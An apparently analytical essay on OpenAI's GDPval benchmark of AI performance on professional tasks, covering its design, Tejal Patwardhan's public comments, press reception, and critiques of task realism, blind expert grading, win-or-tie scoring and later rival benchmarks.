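# How GDPval and Tejal Patwardhan's comments on it were received

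## What GDPval tests, and what Patwardhan said it shows

GDPval tests how well AI models do professional work. OpenAI published it on September 25, 2025. It has 1,320 assignments from 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and film editors. An experienced professional completed each assignment, and that work is the standard for judging what the models produce. The name comes from gross domestic product, because OpenAI chose the occupations from the industries that contribute most to US GDP. Tejal Patwardhan, a researcher at OpenAI, is the first of nine authors who share equal credit for the paper, and spoke to the press about the benchmark.

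The usual measures of AI's economic effect are adoption rates, usage patterns and growth figures. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) argues that all of these lag. Electricity and computers took years or even decades to spread through the economy after their invention, because regulations, habits and procedures had to change along the way. Testing directly what models can do should provide a leading indicator, a measure that moves before the economy does.

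### Choosing the occupations and the experts

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. Within each sector, the team looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the largest total wages.

To decide what counts as digital, the team used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled every task in an occupation as digital or not. The team then weighted the tasks using O*NET's ratings of how frequent, important and relevant each one is to the job. It divided each rating by its maximum, averaged the three, and scaled the results so that the weights within an occupation added up to one. An occupation qualified if its digital tasks carried at least 60% of the weight,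 so jobs with a good deal of physical work could still be included. Registered nurses are on the list, for example, but GDPval covers only the work they do at a computer, such as writing a care plan.

GDPval assigns each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, so private detectives appear under retail trade. Retail has only four occupations on the list, which is why the total is 44 rather than 45. Workers in these 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

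The people who wrote the tasks needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management. They averaged 14 years of experience. Applicants went through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and OpenAI took fewer than one in ten. The task writers' former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing, Massachusetts General Hospital and the US Postal Service.

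Each task has two parts, a request (often with reference files) and a deliverable, which is the finished work product. A generalist first checked that a new task met the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it with the context given, and another expert sent it back to its writer until it passed. Tasks went through five human reviews on average. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation. OpenAI published the prompts and reference files for five per occupation, 220 in all, and calls these the gold subset. The headline results come from these tasks alone.

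These tasks take longer than the questions in most AI tests. GDPval reports an average of seven hours of expert work per task, though half the tasks in the gold subset take five hours or less, and the longest task takes 100. The experts estimated these times, and reviewers from the same occupation checked them.

### One task from request to grade

OpenAI's launch post, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), included one manufacturing task in full. The model takes the role of a manufacturing engineer on an assembly line that builds cable-spooling trucks for underground mines. In the final test of each truck, two workers reel a big spool of cable onto the vehicle and off again, twice. One positions the spool and keeps turning it by hand while the cable runs, and the other connects the cable's free end to the test unit and starts the reeling. The work is awkward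 and somewhat dangerous, and it clutters the area. The manager wants a jig, a purpose-built holding frame, that would let one person run the test.

A PDF that comes with the request gives the dimensions of the cable drum, other design information and the structure the deliverable should follow. The engineer is to design the jig in 3D modelling software, make a presentation from it, and hand in only a PDF with snapshots of the design. The request explicitly leaves stress calculations and cost-benefit analysis for later tasks. OpenAI showed part of the human expert's answer, an exploded view of the proposed design, beside the request.

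Other tasks require less invention. A conference poster for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii who has to write up the procedure for booking guest houses. One attached document contains the steps and another contains the screenshots. The task is to turn them into a clear, professionally branded PDF that the concierge team can follow.

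Grading works by blind pairwise comparison. A professional from the relevant occupation receives the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, ranks the deliverables without being told which came from a person, and writes down the reasons. A comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI ran each model three times on every prompt and had three graders judge each result, so each model's score is based on nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in all. OpenAI also trained an automated grader to predict the experts' preferences, but does not treat it as a full substitute for the experts.

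### The first scores

OpenAI tested four of its own models (GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5) and three from competitors: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. Claude scored highest, with graders rating its deliverable better than or as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5 followed at 38.8% and o3 at 34.1%, both on their high reasoning settings, according to Import AI (2025), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In an appendix, Patwardhan and colleagues give slightly different figures of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 35.2% for o3, along with 12.5% for GPT-4o, which was released in spring 2024. With either figure for GPT-5, OpenAI's score had roughly tripled in a little over a year.

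The 47.6% is a win-or-tie rate, so graders preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of comparisons. Because ties count toward the model's score, a model whose work was as good as the human's could score above 50%. For example, if graders called a tenth of all comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between model and human, the model would score 55%.

Right after giving the 47.6% figure, Patwardhan and colleagues write that model deliverables match or beat the experts' in "just over half the tasks", which does not follow. The launch post has "just under half". TechCrunch reported 49% for Claude, which cannot be a rounding of 47.6%. TechCrunch may have used an earlier count, though this is a guess. The figure to use is 47.6%, which appears in both the version of the paper posted on release day and the later one.

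The graders' written reasons explain the ranking. Claude did best on appearance, with well-formatted documents and slides, and it led on every type of file except plain text. GPT-5 was more accurate, following instructions more carefully and getting more calculations right. It lost mainly because of bad formatting, some of which was easy to fix. Prompting GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submission, along with a few changes to the software around the model, raised its win rate by about five percentage points.

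The strongest models came close to matching the human experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model did poorly in some other sectors. All models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their scores fell steadily as the tasks got longer. OpenAI had another group of experts rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. They most often rated the work usable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a mistaken diagnosis.

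### Patwardhan on measurement, Chatterji on jobs

Patwardhan's fullest statement from the release appears in Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*. Patwardhan said OpenAI finally had a way to measure "how our models perform in the real world" and not only on academic tests, and called this "a key way for us to measure progress towards our goal of AGI". OpenAI's charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so a test made of such work is an obvious way to track progress towards that goal, while exam questions are a poor one. Patwardhan had already worked on an earlier test of this kind, SWE-Lancer, which gave models freelance software projects and valued each at what the client had paid.

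"In the real world" is still a strong phrase for 220 written assignments. OpenAI was more careful in its launch post, where it described GDPval as an early step and warned that the test is one-shot. A model gets the full context in a single prompt and submits one answer, with no chance to ask questions, get feedback or revise.

Speaking to TechCrunch, also in September 2025, Patwardhan expected the upward trend in scores to continue. There was decent evidence for that at the time. Besides the jump from GPT-4o to GPT-5, scores rose when models spent more effort on reasoning, and an experimental version of GPT-5 improved after additional training aimed at GDPval. The rate of improvement was less clear. Axios quoted OpenAI as finding that "the rate of improvement is super-linear", with gains accelerating, but the paper's abstract describes performance as improving "roughly linearly", and the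 launch post describes a clear linear trend. Only four of the seven models tested were OpenAI's, so it would be hard to tell a straight line from a gentle upward curve, but Patwardhan's expectation did not depend on which it was. Scores did keep rising, and the top model in the 2026 poster by Patwardhan and colleagues reached roughly 74% wins and ties.

In both the Axios and TechCrunch reports, the comments on jobs came from Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, not Patwardhan. Chatterji argued that models can increasingly do work that people do now, and that the economic value comes from using them "as a complement to workers". "Your job is going to be different with a different set of tasks," Chatterji told Axios, adding a "maybe", and predicted that the direct effect on the job market would be hard to track.

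OpenAI made the same argument in its launch post, writing that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks" that someone could write down, and that AI would take over routine work and leave people more time for work that needs creativity and judgment. GDPval provides no evidence for this reasonable hope. It compares a model's deliverable with a person's, and a high score is equally consistent with workers using the model and with employers replacing them with it. Chatterji was offering an economist's judgment about what firms will do with the technology.

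Patwardhan discussed testing again at OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, in a session called "Evals in Action" ("evals" is short for "evaluations"). The session covered how to measure progress at the frontier of AI and how to adapt such tests for commercial products. The paper then appeared at ICLR 2026, one of the main machine-learning conferences. For that version, Patwardhan and colleagues slightly changed their description of the benchmark, replacing the 2025 abstract's "real-world economically valuable tasks" with "knowledge-work tasks", which is narrower and more accurate.

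By June 2026, Patwardhan was talking on the OpenAI Podcast about benchmarks that have stopped being informative, either because models have saturated them or because developers have gamed them. A test is saturated when the best models all score too close to the top for it to separate them. Gaming means tuning a model to do well on the test without a matching gain in the work the test is meant to represent. In the GDPval paper, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that because the score comes from comparison, evaluators can get around saturation by replacing the human's deliverable with a stronger model's once humans become too easy to beat. The score would then no longer show how a model compares with a professional. Gaming is harder to rule out. The 220 gold-subset prompts are public, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do better on GDPval in an experiment. The company presented the result as a sign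 of room for improvement, but it also shows that a developer can raise the score by training for it.

### The first headlines

Early coverage mostly got the numbers right but varied in how many of the caveats it included. Axios had the most alarming headline, which described bots "elbowing out" office workers, but its article was milder. It correctly described the 47.6% figure as the share of outputs rated as good as or better than the human experts' work. It also warned that OpenAI's claim of hundredfold savings in time and money left out the human oversight that real workplaces need, and included Chatterji's view that people would keep working. It did not mention that the tasks are one-shot, and it called GPT-5 "a close second" to Claude, though the gap was almost nine points.

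Other outlets focused on OpenAI having published a test that a competitor won. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* treated this as radical transparency by OpenAI and reported that Claude had led in eight of the nine sectors. It also made an error that is easy to make from the chart, describing the win rate as the share of cases in which the AI did better than an expert, when the figure also included ties. The article included none of OpenAI's warnings about the limits of the tasks and concluded that Claude is better at actual work.

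The Decoder reported that top models had reached "expert territory", but attributed the claim to OpenAI in its headline. It added that actual jobs are much more than a series of separate tasks and that about 30 tasks per occupation is not many. Sherwood News asked in its headline how well top models can do these jobs. Import AI considered the speed and cost figures more significant than the scores.

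Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, published the following week, was the most careful of the early reports. It called the method rigorous and said OpenAI was the first to seriously test AI on the broad range of jobs that an economy depends on. It also discussed the weak points at some length. Models did well when the brief, the data and the formatting rules were all laid out, but seemed to do less well in occupations that depend on long-term relationships or on working out what a client really wants. Different graders might also give different weight to accuracy and appearance.

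Transformer also doubted OpenAI's reassurance about routine work. It argued that junior lawyers learn by drafting memos, and young scientists by doing their lab's dull jobs. If models can do most of the work that can be written down as a task, many companies will stop hiring people to do it, and beginners will lose their way of becoming experts. Like Chatterji's argument, this one is about what employers will do, and the GDPval scores can't show which is right.

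Transformer also objected to the tasks themselves. The experts wrote tasks they considered representative of their profession, but people in the same profession can spend their days quite differently. A recreation worker who runs a summer camp might think first of managing activities and renting equipment, while one at a city community center might spend far more time scheduling the building and filling in forms.

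## Whether the tasks resemble real work

The recreation worker is one example in a wider dispute over how closely GDPval's tasks match the daily work of people in the 44 occupations. OpenAI put considerable effort into making the tasks realistic, and several critics give it credit for that. Most of their objections concern what the tasks leave out.

### The case for realism

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that the tasks are realistic because they are based on actual work products, take experts hours to complete, and include reference files, and because human reviewers checked every task at least three times.

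The phrase "actual work products" needs a small qualification. In its launch post, OpenAI said a deliverable could be an existing work product or "a similarly constructed piece of work product." Contributors also had to leave personal and confidential information out of their submissions, and when reviewers found any, the writers replaced it with realistic fictional data. Privacy required this, but it means the reference files are partly reconstructions.

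The tasks also have fewer files than the claim suggests. A task in the gold subset can have up to 17, but the average is 1.19 and 43% of the tasks have none, according to *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the data company Surge AI.

The review process is the strongest reason to think the tasks resemble real work. Writers first had to produce a practice task that satisfied an experienced reviewer. OpenAI's models then screened each real submission for problems such as missing files or a job that would take only five minutes, though writers could overrule them. Experts gave the gold-subset tasks an average rating of 4.5 on a five-point scale for representativeness. This is weaker evidence than outsiders' ratings would be, because most of the project's reviewers came from the same pool of paid experts as the task writers.

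The gold subset covers 26 of the 41 broad work activities in O*NET, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that Patwardhan and colleagues count in the database, or about 14%. It has five assignments per occupation, so it could not have covered many more specific tasks.

### A complete brief

A GDPval request contains everything needed to do the task, but people at work often have to find out what the task is first. OpenAI gave the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right way to help, a step GDPval leaves out.

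Under the review rules, a request that a colleague could not complete without calling someone for more information would have failed. The rule makes sense because a comparison between a model and a person is hard to interpret if one had more information than the other. Transformer described this as a familiar dilemma in science, where experiments are rarely both tightly controlled and true to life.

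Expert graders called 89% of the gold-subset prompts well specified, meaning that they matched real-world expectations of clarity and detail, and called fewer than 3% overspecified. But Patwardhan and colleagues write in their section on limitations that working out the full context of a task often takes effort in real life. The ratings suggest that GDPval's prompts resemble good briefs, but they don't show how often workers receive such briefs.

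To test how much the brief matters, Patwardhan and colleagues rewrote the prompts to leave out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and how to format the deliverable. The new prompts averaged 42% of the original length. GPT-5 did the tasks from these prompts, and human experts graded the results.

GPT-5 did worse, and had particular trouble working out the missing context. The GDPval paper gives the size of the drop only in a chart. The experiment used an earlier version of the gold subset, so its win rates don't match the headline ones.

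The result implies that a GDPval score depends partly on the prompt writer's work, so an employer who sends a model a vague request should expect worse work than the score suggests. It does not show that people would do better with the same request, because Patwardhan and colleagues describe collecting new work from GPT-5 but not from professionals. The original human deliverables came from the people who had written the tasks and knew exactly what they wanted. Some of the drop could come from GPT-5 failing to guess a preferred format, which a new employee might also get wrong.

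Dan Shipper, who runs the newsletter and software company Every, made a broader version of this objection. In Every's *Smuggled Intelligence* (2025), he accepted that AI progress is real but argued that GDPval, read correctly, points to more work for humans, because what the models do relies on hidden human intelligence. Every's *After Automation* (2026) expands on this, arguing that any benchmark has to begin with a prompt, and that the person who writes it has already decided what matters and roughly how to approach the problem.

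Shipper's example is Every's programming test, which gives a model a badly built codebase and a casual request to plan a rewrite from first principles. Even this request identifies a rewrite as the answer and the code for live document collaboration as the place to look. GPT-5.5 scored 62 out of 100 on its best run, compared with the high 80s or low 90s for a senior engineer. Shipper argues that a different prompt would have produced a different score.

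This is true of GDPval, but it proves less than Shipper wants. Human employees also work from other people's instructions, and a benchmark can give a model less to start from and test whether it works out the problem for itself.

### Shorter requests and messier files

DAYJOB does this. Its 130 tasks come from professionals in health care and finance, and Finley and colleagues compare them directly with GDPval's gold subset:

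| | GDPval gold subset | DAYJOB health care | DAYJOB finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 | 50 | 80 |
| Average length of request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |
| Average number of input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Average estimated working time | 6.7 hours | 13.6 hours | 16.6 hours |

The finance figures for request length and files cover the 50 tasks that Surge AI has published. Even GDPval's shortest request, at 100 words, is longer than 94% of the health-care requests. If GDPval's prompts were about as long during the reduced-context experiment, the shortened ones would have averaged around 140 words, still well above the average in either half of DAYJOB.

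The files include irrelevant, outdated and contradictory material on purpose. In one finance task, a fund administrator is about to send a new client its first reports and asks whether anything should stop them from going out. The 13 files contain a share price quoted in South African cents but entered as if it were in rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two much smaller pricing problems and advised holding the reports, but it missed this error and wrote that it had found no other reason to delay.

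In a health-care task, an urgent-care clinician wants the lab results interpreted before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a form of facial paralysis. The chart also records neck pain and slightly slurred speech, which could indicate a torn artery. GPT-5.6 Sol considered a vascular cause but decided not to question the diagnosis and found the discharge reasonable. The engineer in GDPval's cable-spooling task, by contrast, is told what is wrong with the current process, what to design and what to hand in.

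The best model on DAYJOB, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of attempts in health care and 23.9% in finance. The median across the 30 model configurations tested was 0.6% in health care and 2.5% in finance. These pass rates are not comparable with GDPval's much higher scores, because a DAYJOB attempt passes only if an AI judge finds that it meets every one of the task's criteria, typically around 50. When Finley and colleagues required only 90% of the criteria, Opus 5.5 passed 62.4% of attempts in health care and 58.3% in finance. They report no scores for human professionals, who might also miss one or two of 50 criteria.

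The individual failures are more informative than the pass rates. In them, models accept a false premise or overlook the one number that matters, and GDPval's detailed briefs give models fewer chances to make such mistakes. Newer models make fewer of them, but Claude Opus 5 still passed only 8.4% and 11.3%.

DAYJOB is still one-shot, however. It instructs the model to infer what it needs from the files and not to ask for clarification, and reviewers check that the files are sufficient. So it tests whether a model can find the problem in many records, but not whether it can get information by asking a colleague.

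### The rest of the job

Patwardhan and colleagues write that GDPval also excludes tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge (know-how that people have but haven't written down), personally identifiable information, proprietary software or communication between people. The last exclusion is the largest. Twelve of the 44 occupations are managers or first-line supervisors, including supervisors of police officers and of shop staff, and much of their work is dealing with other people.

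Andrey Fradkin, one of the two economists who host the podcast Justified Posteriors, argued in *Evaluating GDPVal, OpenAI's Eval for Economic Value* that much knowledge work is coordination, consensus-building and decision-making, and that a model that writes the report has not done that part. He called this the "meeting problem". Transformer likewise pointed to what happens between tasks, such as sitting in meetings or slowly earning a client's trust.

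Fradkin and co-host Seth Benzell praised the work of defining the tasks as a real contribution to measuring productivity. But they had expected AI to beat a paid professional about 10% of the time, and after reading the paper they raised their estimate only to 25–30%, well below Claude's 47.6%.

OpenAI replies that GDPval is a first version and that later ones will be more interactive. I think the scores can't support a better reply, because they are evidence only about work such as reports and spreadsheets, which is a real part of these jobs but not the whole.

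It is hard to say how large a part of a job GDPval tests. The 60% threshold for digital tasks, which OpenAI calls a starting point, depends on more than how often people do each task, so it need not mean 60% of anyone's hours. OpenAI's launch post describes the qualifying tasks as those that involve no physical work or manual labour. By that definition, a phone call to a client could help an occupation qualify, even though GDPval leaves such calls out. The share of a job that GDPval tests may therefore be well below 60%, and its scores don't measure performance on the rest.

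Patwardhan and colleagues checked their digital measure against an established economic classification of work. As expected, the digital share rose with non-routine cognitive work and fell with routine and manual work. This supports the labelling of tasks, but it doesn't show that the results apply to tasks GDPval omits.

Patwardhan and colleagues stated the scope more clearly in the ICLR version of the paper. The proceedings abstract has the phrase "knowledge-work tasks", which they narrowed to "digital knowledge-work tasks" in the paper itself. They kept "real-world" and did not change the title.

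Both the launch post and the October 2025 paper had already mentioned the restriction to knowledge work, but further down. The conference version also moves the exclusion of physical and interpersonal work to the top of the limitations, ahead of the small number of tasks, and adds a warning that people could misuse the results to make "premature claims about job replacement". It doesn't explain the new wording, so it is unclear whether the conference's reviewers influenced it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks benchmarks, has perhaps the most exact short description, in which "real-world" describes the occupations and not the tasks: "well-specified tasks drawn from selected real-world occupations".

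### Which work is worth testing

A more recent objection is that GDPval tests the wrong occupations. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, call it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP or the O*NET categories. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from the few sectors where the most capable models earn back their high cost, and want benchmarks to focus on those sectors. They also consider GDPval badly out of date because OpenAI designed it before AI agents were widely used.

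GDPx covers eleven domains, including chip design, quantitative trading, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. A follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), reports that 14 specialist partners helped make the benchmark's 206 tasks. The best model scored 12% when GDPx came out at the start of November, and by November 26 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%.

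This design is sensible for telling the strongest models apart, although nearly every model scored zero on the finance and legal tasks at launch, so those tasks did little to distinguish them. It is less suited to GDPval's purpose, because revenue for AI companies is a poor guide to how many workers AI will affect. A cheap model that could do an order clerk's paperwork might earn its developer very little but still matter a great deal to order clerks. Kan and colleagues also chose their domains based on a forecast of where AI will be profitable, and a benchmark built on that forecast can't show that it was wrong. In GDPval's first results, government was one of the sectors where the best models came closest to the human experts, and GDPx would have missed this.

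Patwardhan and colleagues make a similar case for breadth, arguing that their approach covers areas where people are only beginning to use AI. Their coverage is limited, however. According to the ICLR version, they could not afford to include every industry or occupation, so they started with the largest. GDP also affects the result less than the name suggests. It helped determine which occupations were included, but each one supplies five tasks to the gold subset, so concierges count as much as software developers in the headline score.

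## Whether blind expert comparison measures quality

A model's GDPval score depends entirely on whether people preferred its work to a human expert's. There is no answer key to check their judgments against, so the score can be no more reliable than those judgments.

### From deliverables to a score

OpenAI recruited extra professionals to make nine blind comparisons per model on each gold-subset task. They needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation, and they filled in a questionnaire about it. Their pay was at least $40 an hour and did not depend on how the models did. None of the paper's authors did any of the grading.

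Patwardhan and colleagues report that graders spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they saw it, while an expert needed about 404 minutes to do it. Graders therefore had time to read a report carefully, but probably not to redo its calculations.

OpenAI used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure, and factual errors came up in 2% to 3% of each model's samples. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that such errors are relatively rare. But the count includes only errors that a grader noticed and mentioned, so it would leave out a wrong figure that nobody checked.

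Axios reported that the graders used detailed rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer. But the paper describes rubrics only for the automated grader, so the human graders may have had a lot of freedom to decide what mattered most.

The main argument for blind expert comparison is that open-ended work has many good answers. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a team at OpenAI that trains models after their initial training, made this point in *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview published by The Transcript Desk. An expert can list all the bugs in a program, and software can then check a model's answer against the list. But there is no single best website, so two websites can't be ranked by checking them against a list, though a professional can still compare them.

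OpenAI can swap in a stronger baseline once models beat the humans, but that doesn't help if nobody can tell which deliverable is better. Dubois noted that as models overtake most people in a field, fewer people can judge their work.

### Wins, ties and parity

Suppose graders compare a model's work with a human's 100 times. They prefer the model's work in 38 cases and the human's in 52, and call the other 10 ties. The model's win rate is 38%, and its win-or-tie rate is 48%. Both figures are correct, but "48%" sounds like near-equality even though the graders preferred the human's work more often.

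Two equally good professionals who also tied 10% of the time would each have a win-or-tie rate of 55%.

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Win rate | Win-or-tie rate | Counting a tie as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented model | 38 | 10 | 52 | 38% | 48% | 43% |
| One of two equal professionals | 45 | 10 | 45 | 45% | 55% | 50% |

Because ties are counted as wins, parity is 50% plus half the share of ties. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% is 2.4 points below 50%, but if a tenth of its comparisons were ties, it was 7.4 points below parity. Counting each tie as half a win would put parity at 50% regardless of the number of ties.

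The public GDPval leaderboard gives both the win rate and the rate of wins and ties together. Epoch AI charts the win rate by default, so a model can look weaker on its chart than in OpenAI's headline figures. The GDPval paper uses the terms loosely. An appendix reports a win rate of 39.0% for GPT-5 and defines win rate as the share of deliverables rated better than the human's, but the figure probably includes ties, because it is so close to the 38.8% for wins and ties together.

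### How often graders agree

Human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. In that figure, two graders count as agreeing fully if they gave the same verdict, half if only one called a tie, and not at all if one preferred the model's work and the other the human's.

Agreement of 71% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Two graders who gave random verdicts in the proportions of the invented example would agree about 51% of the time, and with this formula chance agreement can't fall below 50%. Chance agreement is higher for weak models, because graders who nearly always choose the human's work will nearly always agree with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues did find that agreement was highest on the less capable models and lower on the strong ones, where the comparison with humans is most in doubt.

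Some disagreement among graders is reasonable, since two good lawyers can prefer different memos. With 1,980 comparisons per model, much of the random variation averages out. But random mistakes also pull scores toward 50%, so careless grading would make a model that is behind look closer to the experts than it is. If a model should win 30% of comparisons and graders got a fifth of their verdicts backwards, it would win 38%.

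OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-5's losses gives an idea of how unstable the verdicts are. Other experts reviewed deliverables that had lost to the human's, and in 23% of their ratings they judged the model's work better. Adding these to GPT-5's score would be wrong, because the paper describes no similar check of the model's wins, and some of those would presumably have been reversed too.

More grading can't make up for the small number of tasks. Nine comparisons of the same task improve the verdict on that task but provide no information about other work in the occupation. The human work in each comparison is also a single deliverable by one person, who may have done unusually well or badly.

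### Recognisable style and attractive layout

The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI removed model names from the filenames but did not change the content or style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have been able to tell where a deliverable came from. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs also contained stray black squares, which a human professional would be unlikely to leave in.

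A grader who recognised a machine's work might score it lower out of distrust, or higher because they were impressed that a machine had done it, so the overall effect on the scores is hard to know. Asking graders to guess which deliverable a human had made would have shown how often they could tell, but the paper reports no such test.

Layout is a more serious concern. An update to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) pointed out that scores varied widely by file type. Claude scored 14% on plain text, but 46% on PDFs, 45% on Excel files and 48% on PowerPoint. GPT-5 scored 22% on plain text and 36% on Excel files. The Decoder thought that neat formatting and strong visuals, which plain text lacks, were probably swaying graders even when the content was no better.

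Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. A model might do badly on them because they are harder for it, or because the human experts are better at them. GPT-5's results also fit The Decoder's explanation poorly, because it too scored much higher on Excel files than on plain text, even though its formatting was often broken. To separate the effect of layout from differences between the tasks, OpenAI would need to give graders the same content with good and bad layouts.

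OpenAI came closest to that test with the new prompt that helped raise GPT-5's win rate by about five points. The prompt eliminated the black squares and cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. But OpenAI also used it to tell GPT-5 to check its work for correctness, and had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts, so the gain can't be attributed to better layout alone.

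Layout is also part of the job. A client may be unable to use a slide deck with text running off the page, however good the analysis is. But a single ranking combines appearance and substance in unknown proportions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, describes an alternative in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In a later test called AA-Briefcase, the firm has judges compare the quality of the analysis and the presentation separately, and it checks specific requirements against a rubric.

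### How bad a loss can be

A preference shows which deliverable is better, but not how bad the worse one is. A report with a clumsy chart and a report that recommends fraud both count as one loss.

In the follow-up on GPT-5's losses, 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, this suggests that around 18 in every 100 of its deliverables were unusable or worse, including about two that were catastrophic. This rough estimate assumes that the ratings hold for all of GPT-5's losses and that none of its winning deliverables was unusable.

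The paper gives no matching figures for the human deliverables, so it is unclear how often experienced professionals produce unusable work. Still, an employer would want to know the rate of catastrophic errors as well as the win rate, because two models could each win half their comparisons while one made dangerous mistakes far more often.

### OpenAI as examiner and contestant

OpenAI designed the test, arranged the grading and published the scores, and its own models were among those tested. The strongest evidence against simple favouritism is that Claude came first. OpenAI also ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps to get their best results, which gave Claude access to a new feature for creating files.

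OpenAI still has a conflict of interest even though a rival's model won. It benefits if people believe that AI in general is close to expert level, and Claude's score supports that belief as much as GPT-5's does. OpenAI also trains models and can use what it learns from the test. Dubois said that anyone who builds an evaluation is essentially building a way to generate training data, and that developers end up training on similar data even without targeting the test. Claude's lead in 2025 doesn't rule out this effect in later results.

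Publishing the gold subset helps more, because outsiders can inspect the tasks and try them on any model. But the release contains only prompts and reference files, so outsiders can't use it to recheck the experts' verdicts. Repeating the grading would cost about $79,000 per model, assuming 1,980 separate comparisons of one hour each at the minimum pay of $40 an hour. Few outsiders are likely to pay that, so most use a cheaper method.

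### Replacing the experts

OpenAI's own cheaper method is an automated grader based on GPT-5. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and an expert-written rubric. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, five points below the humans' agreement with each other. Chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement, so the gap is larger than it seems.

The grader's judgments also matched those of humans less closely on work from OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models often favour their own output. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably, for example when checking the work required internet access or a programming language other than Python.

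Rubrics make the judge's job easier by breaking it into smaller questions. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several models judged whether responses to 101 tasks met each criterion in a rubric. *PRBench* measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.59 between the two experts and 0.61 between GPT-4.1 and the experts. Correcting GDPval's 71% agreement for chance in a similar way gives at most about 0.42.

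Experts seem to agree more readily on whether a memo mentions a particular risk than on which of two memos is better. But a rubric leaves much of the judgment to the person who wrote it. If the writer left out something important, a deliverable gets no credit for including it and can get a perfect score without it.

Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA uses the 220 public tasks but compares two models' submissions with each other instead of comparing a model's submission with a human's. Each model works in the firm's own software, with web access and up to 250 steps. One of three models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5) then judges which submission is better without being told which models produced them. Using judges from three companies should reduce favouritism toward any one company's models, but it can't remove biases that all three judges share, such as a preference for certain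 layouts.

The results are Elo ratings, best known from chess, which depend on each model's results against other models. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 and rates the other models relative to it. In the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and Meta's Muse Wonder Full has 1857. Both ratings have a margin of error of about 25 points, so the order at the top is uncertain.

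On the usual Elo scale, a 266-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons with the model rated 1600. It doesn't show how often Claude would beat a lawyer or a nurse, because the ratings would be the same whether every model on the list was better than the professionals or worse. Converting the ratings to GDPval's original scale would require including the professionals' deliverables in the same comparisons.

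*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026), by researchers from Tencent and Fudan University, lists "GDPval" scores out of 100, which are easier to misread than Elo ratings because they look like percentages. Claude Opus 5.0 scores 91.0, which a reader could easily take to mean that it matched or beat experts 91% of the time. But Qwen3-Coder, an open model from 2025, scores 67.7 in the same table, 20 points above what Claude Opus 4.1 got from OpenAI's expert graders that year. Such a large gap in favour of an older coding model suggests that the two scales measure different things, even though they share a name and a set of tasks.

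## What GDPval can say about automation and future progress

OpenAI presented GDPval as a leading indicator of AI's effect on the economy. For that to be true, its scores must rise before the usual economic measures do and help predict later changes in those measures. The scores did rise first, but showing that they predict anything about jobs is much harder.

### The case for a leading indicator

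Economic data lag, so a government that waited for them might learn about a big change in office work only when most of it was over. A capability test can give earlier warning because firms can't automate work that no model can do. GPT-4o's low score of 12.5% was therefore good evidence that firms could not yet automate this kind of work wholesale. A high score is weaker evidence that firms can automate the work, because a lack of capability is only one of several obstacles.

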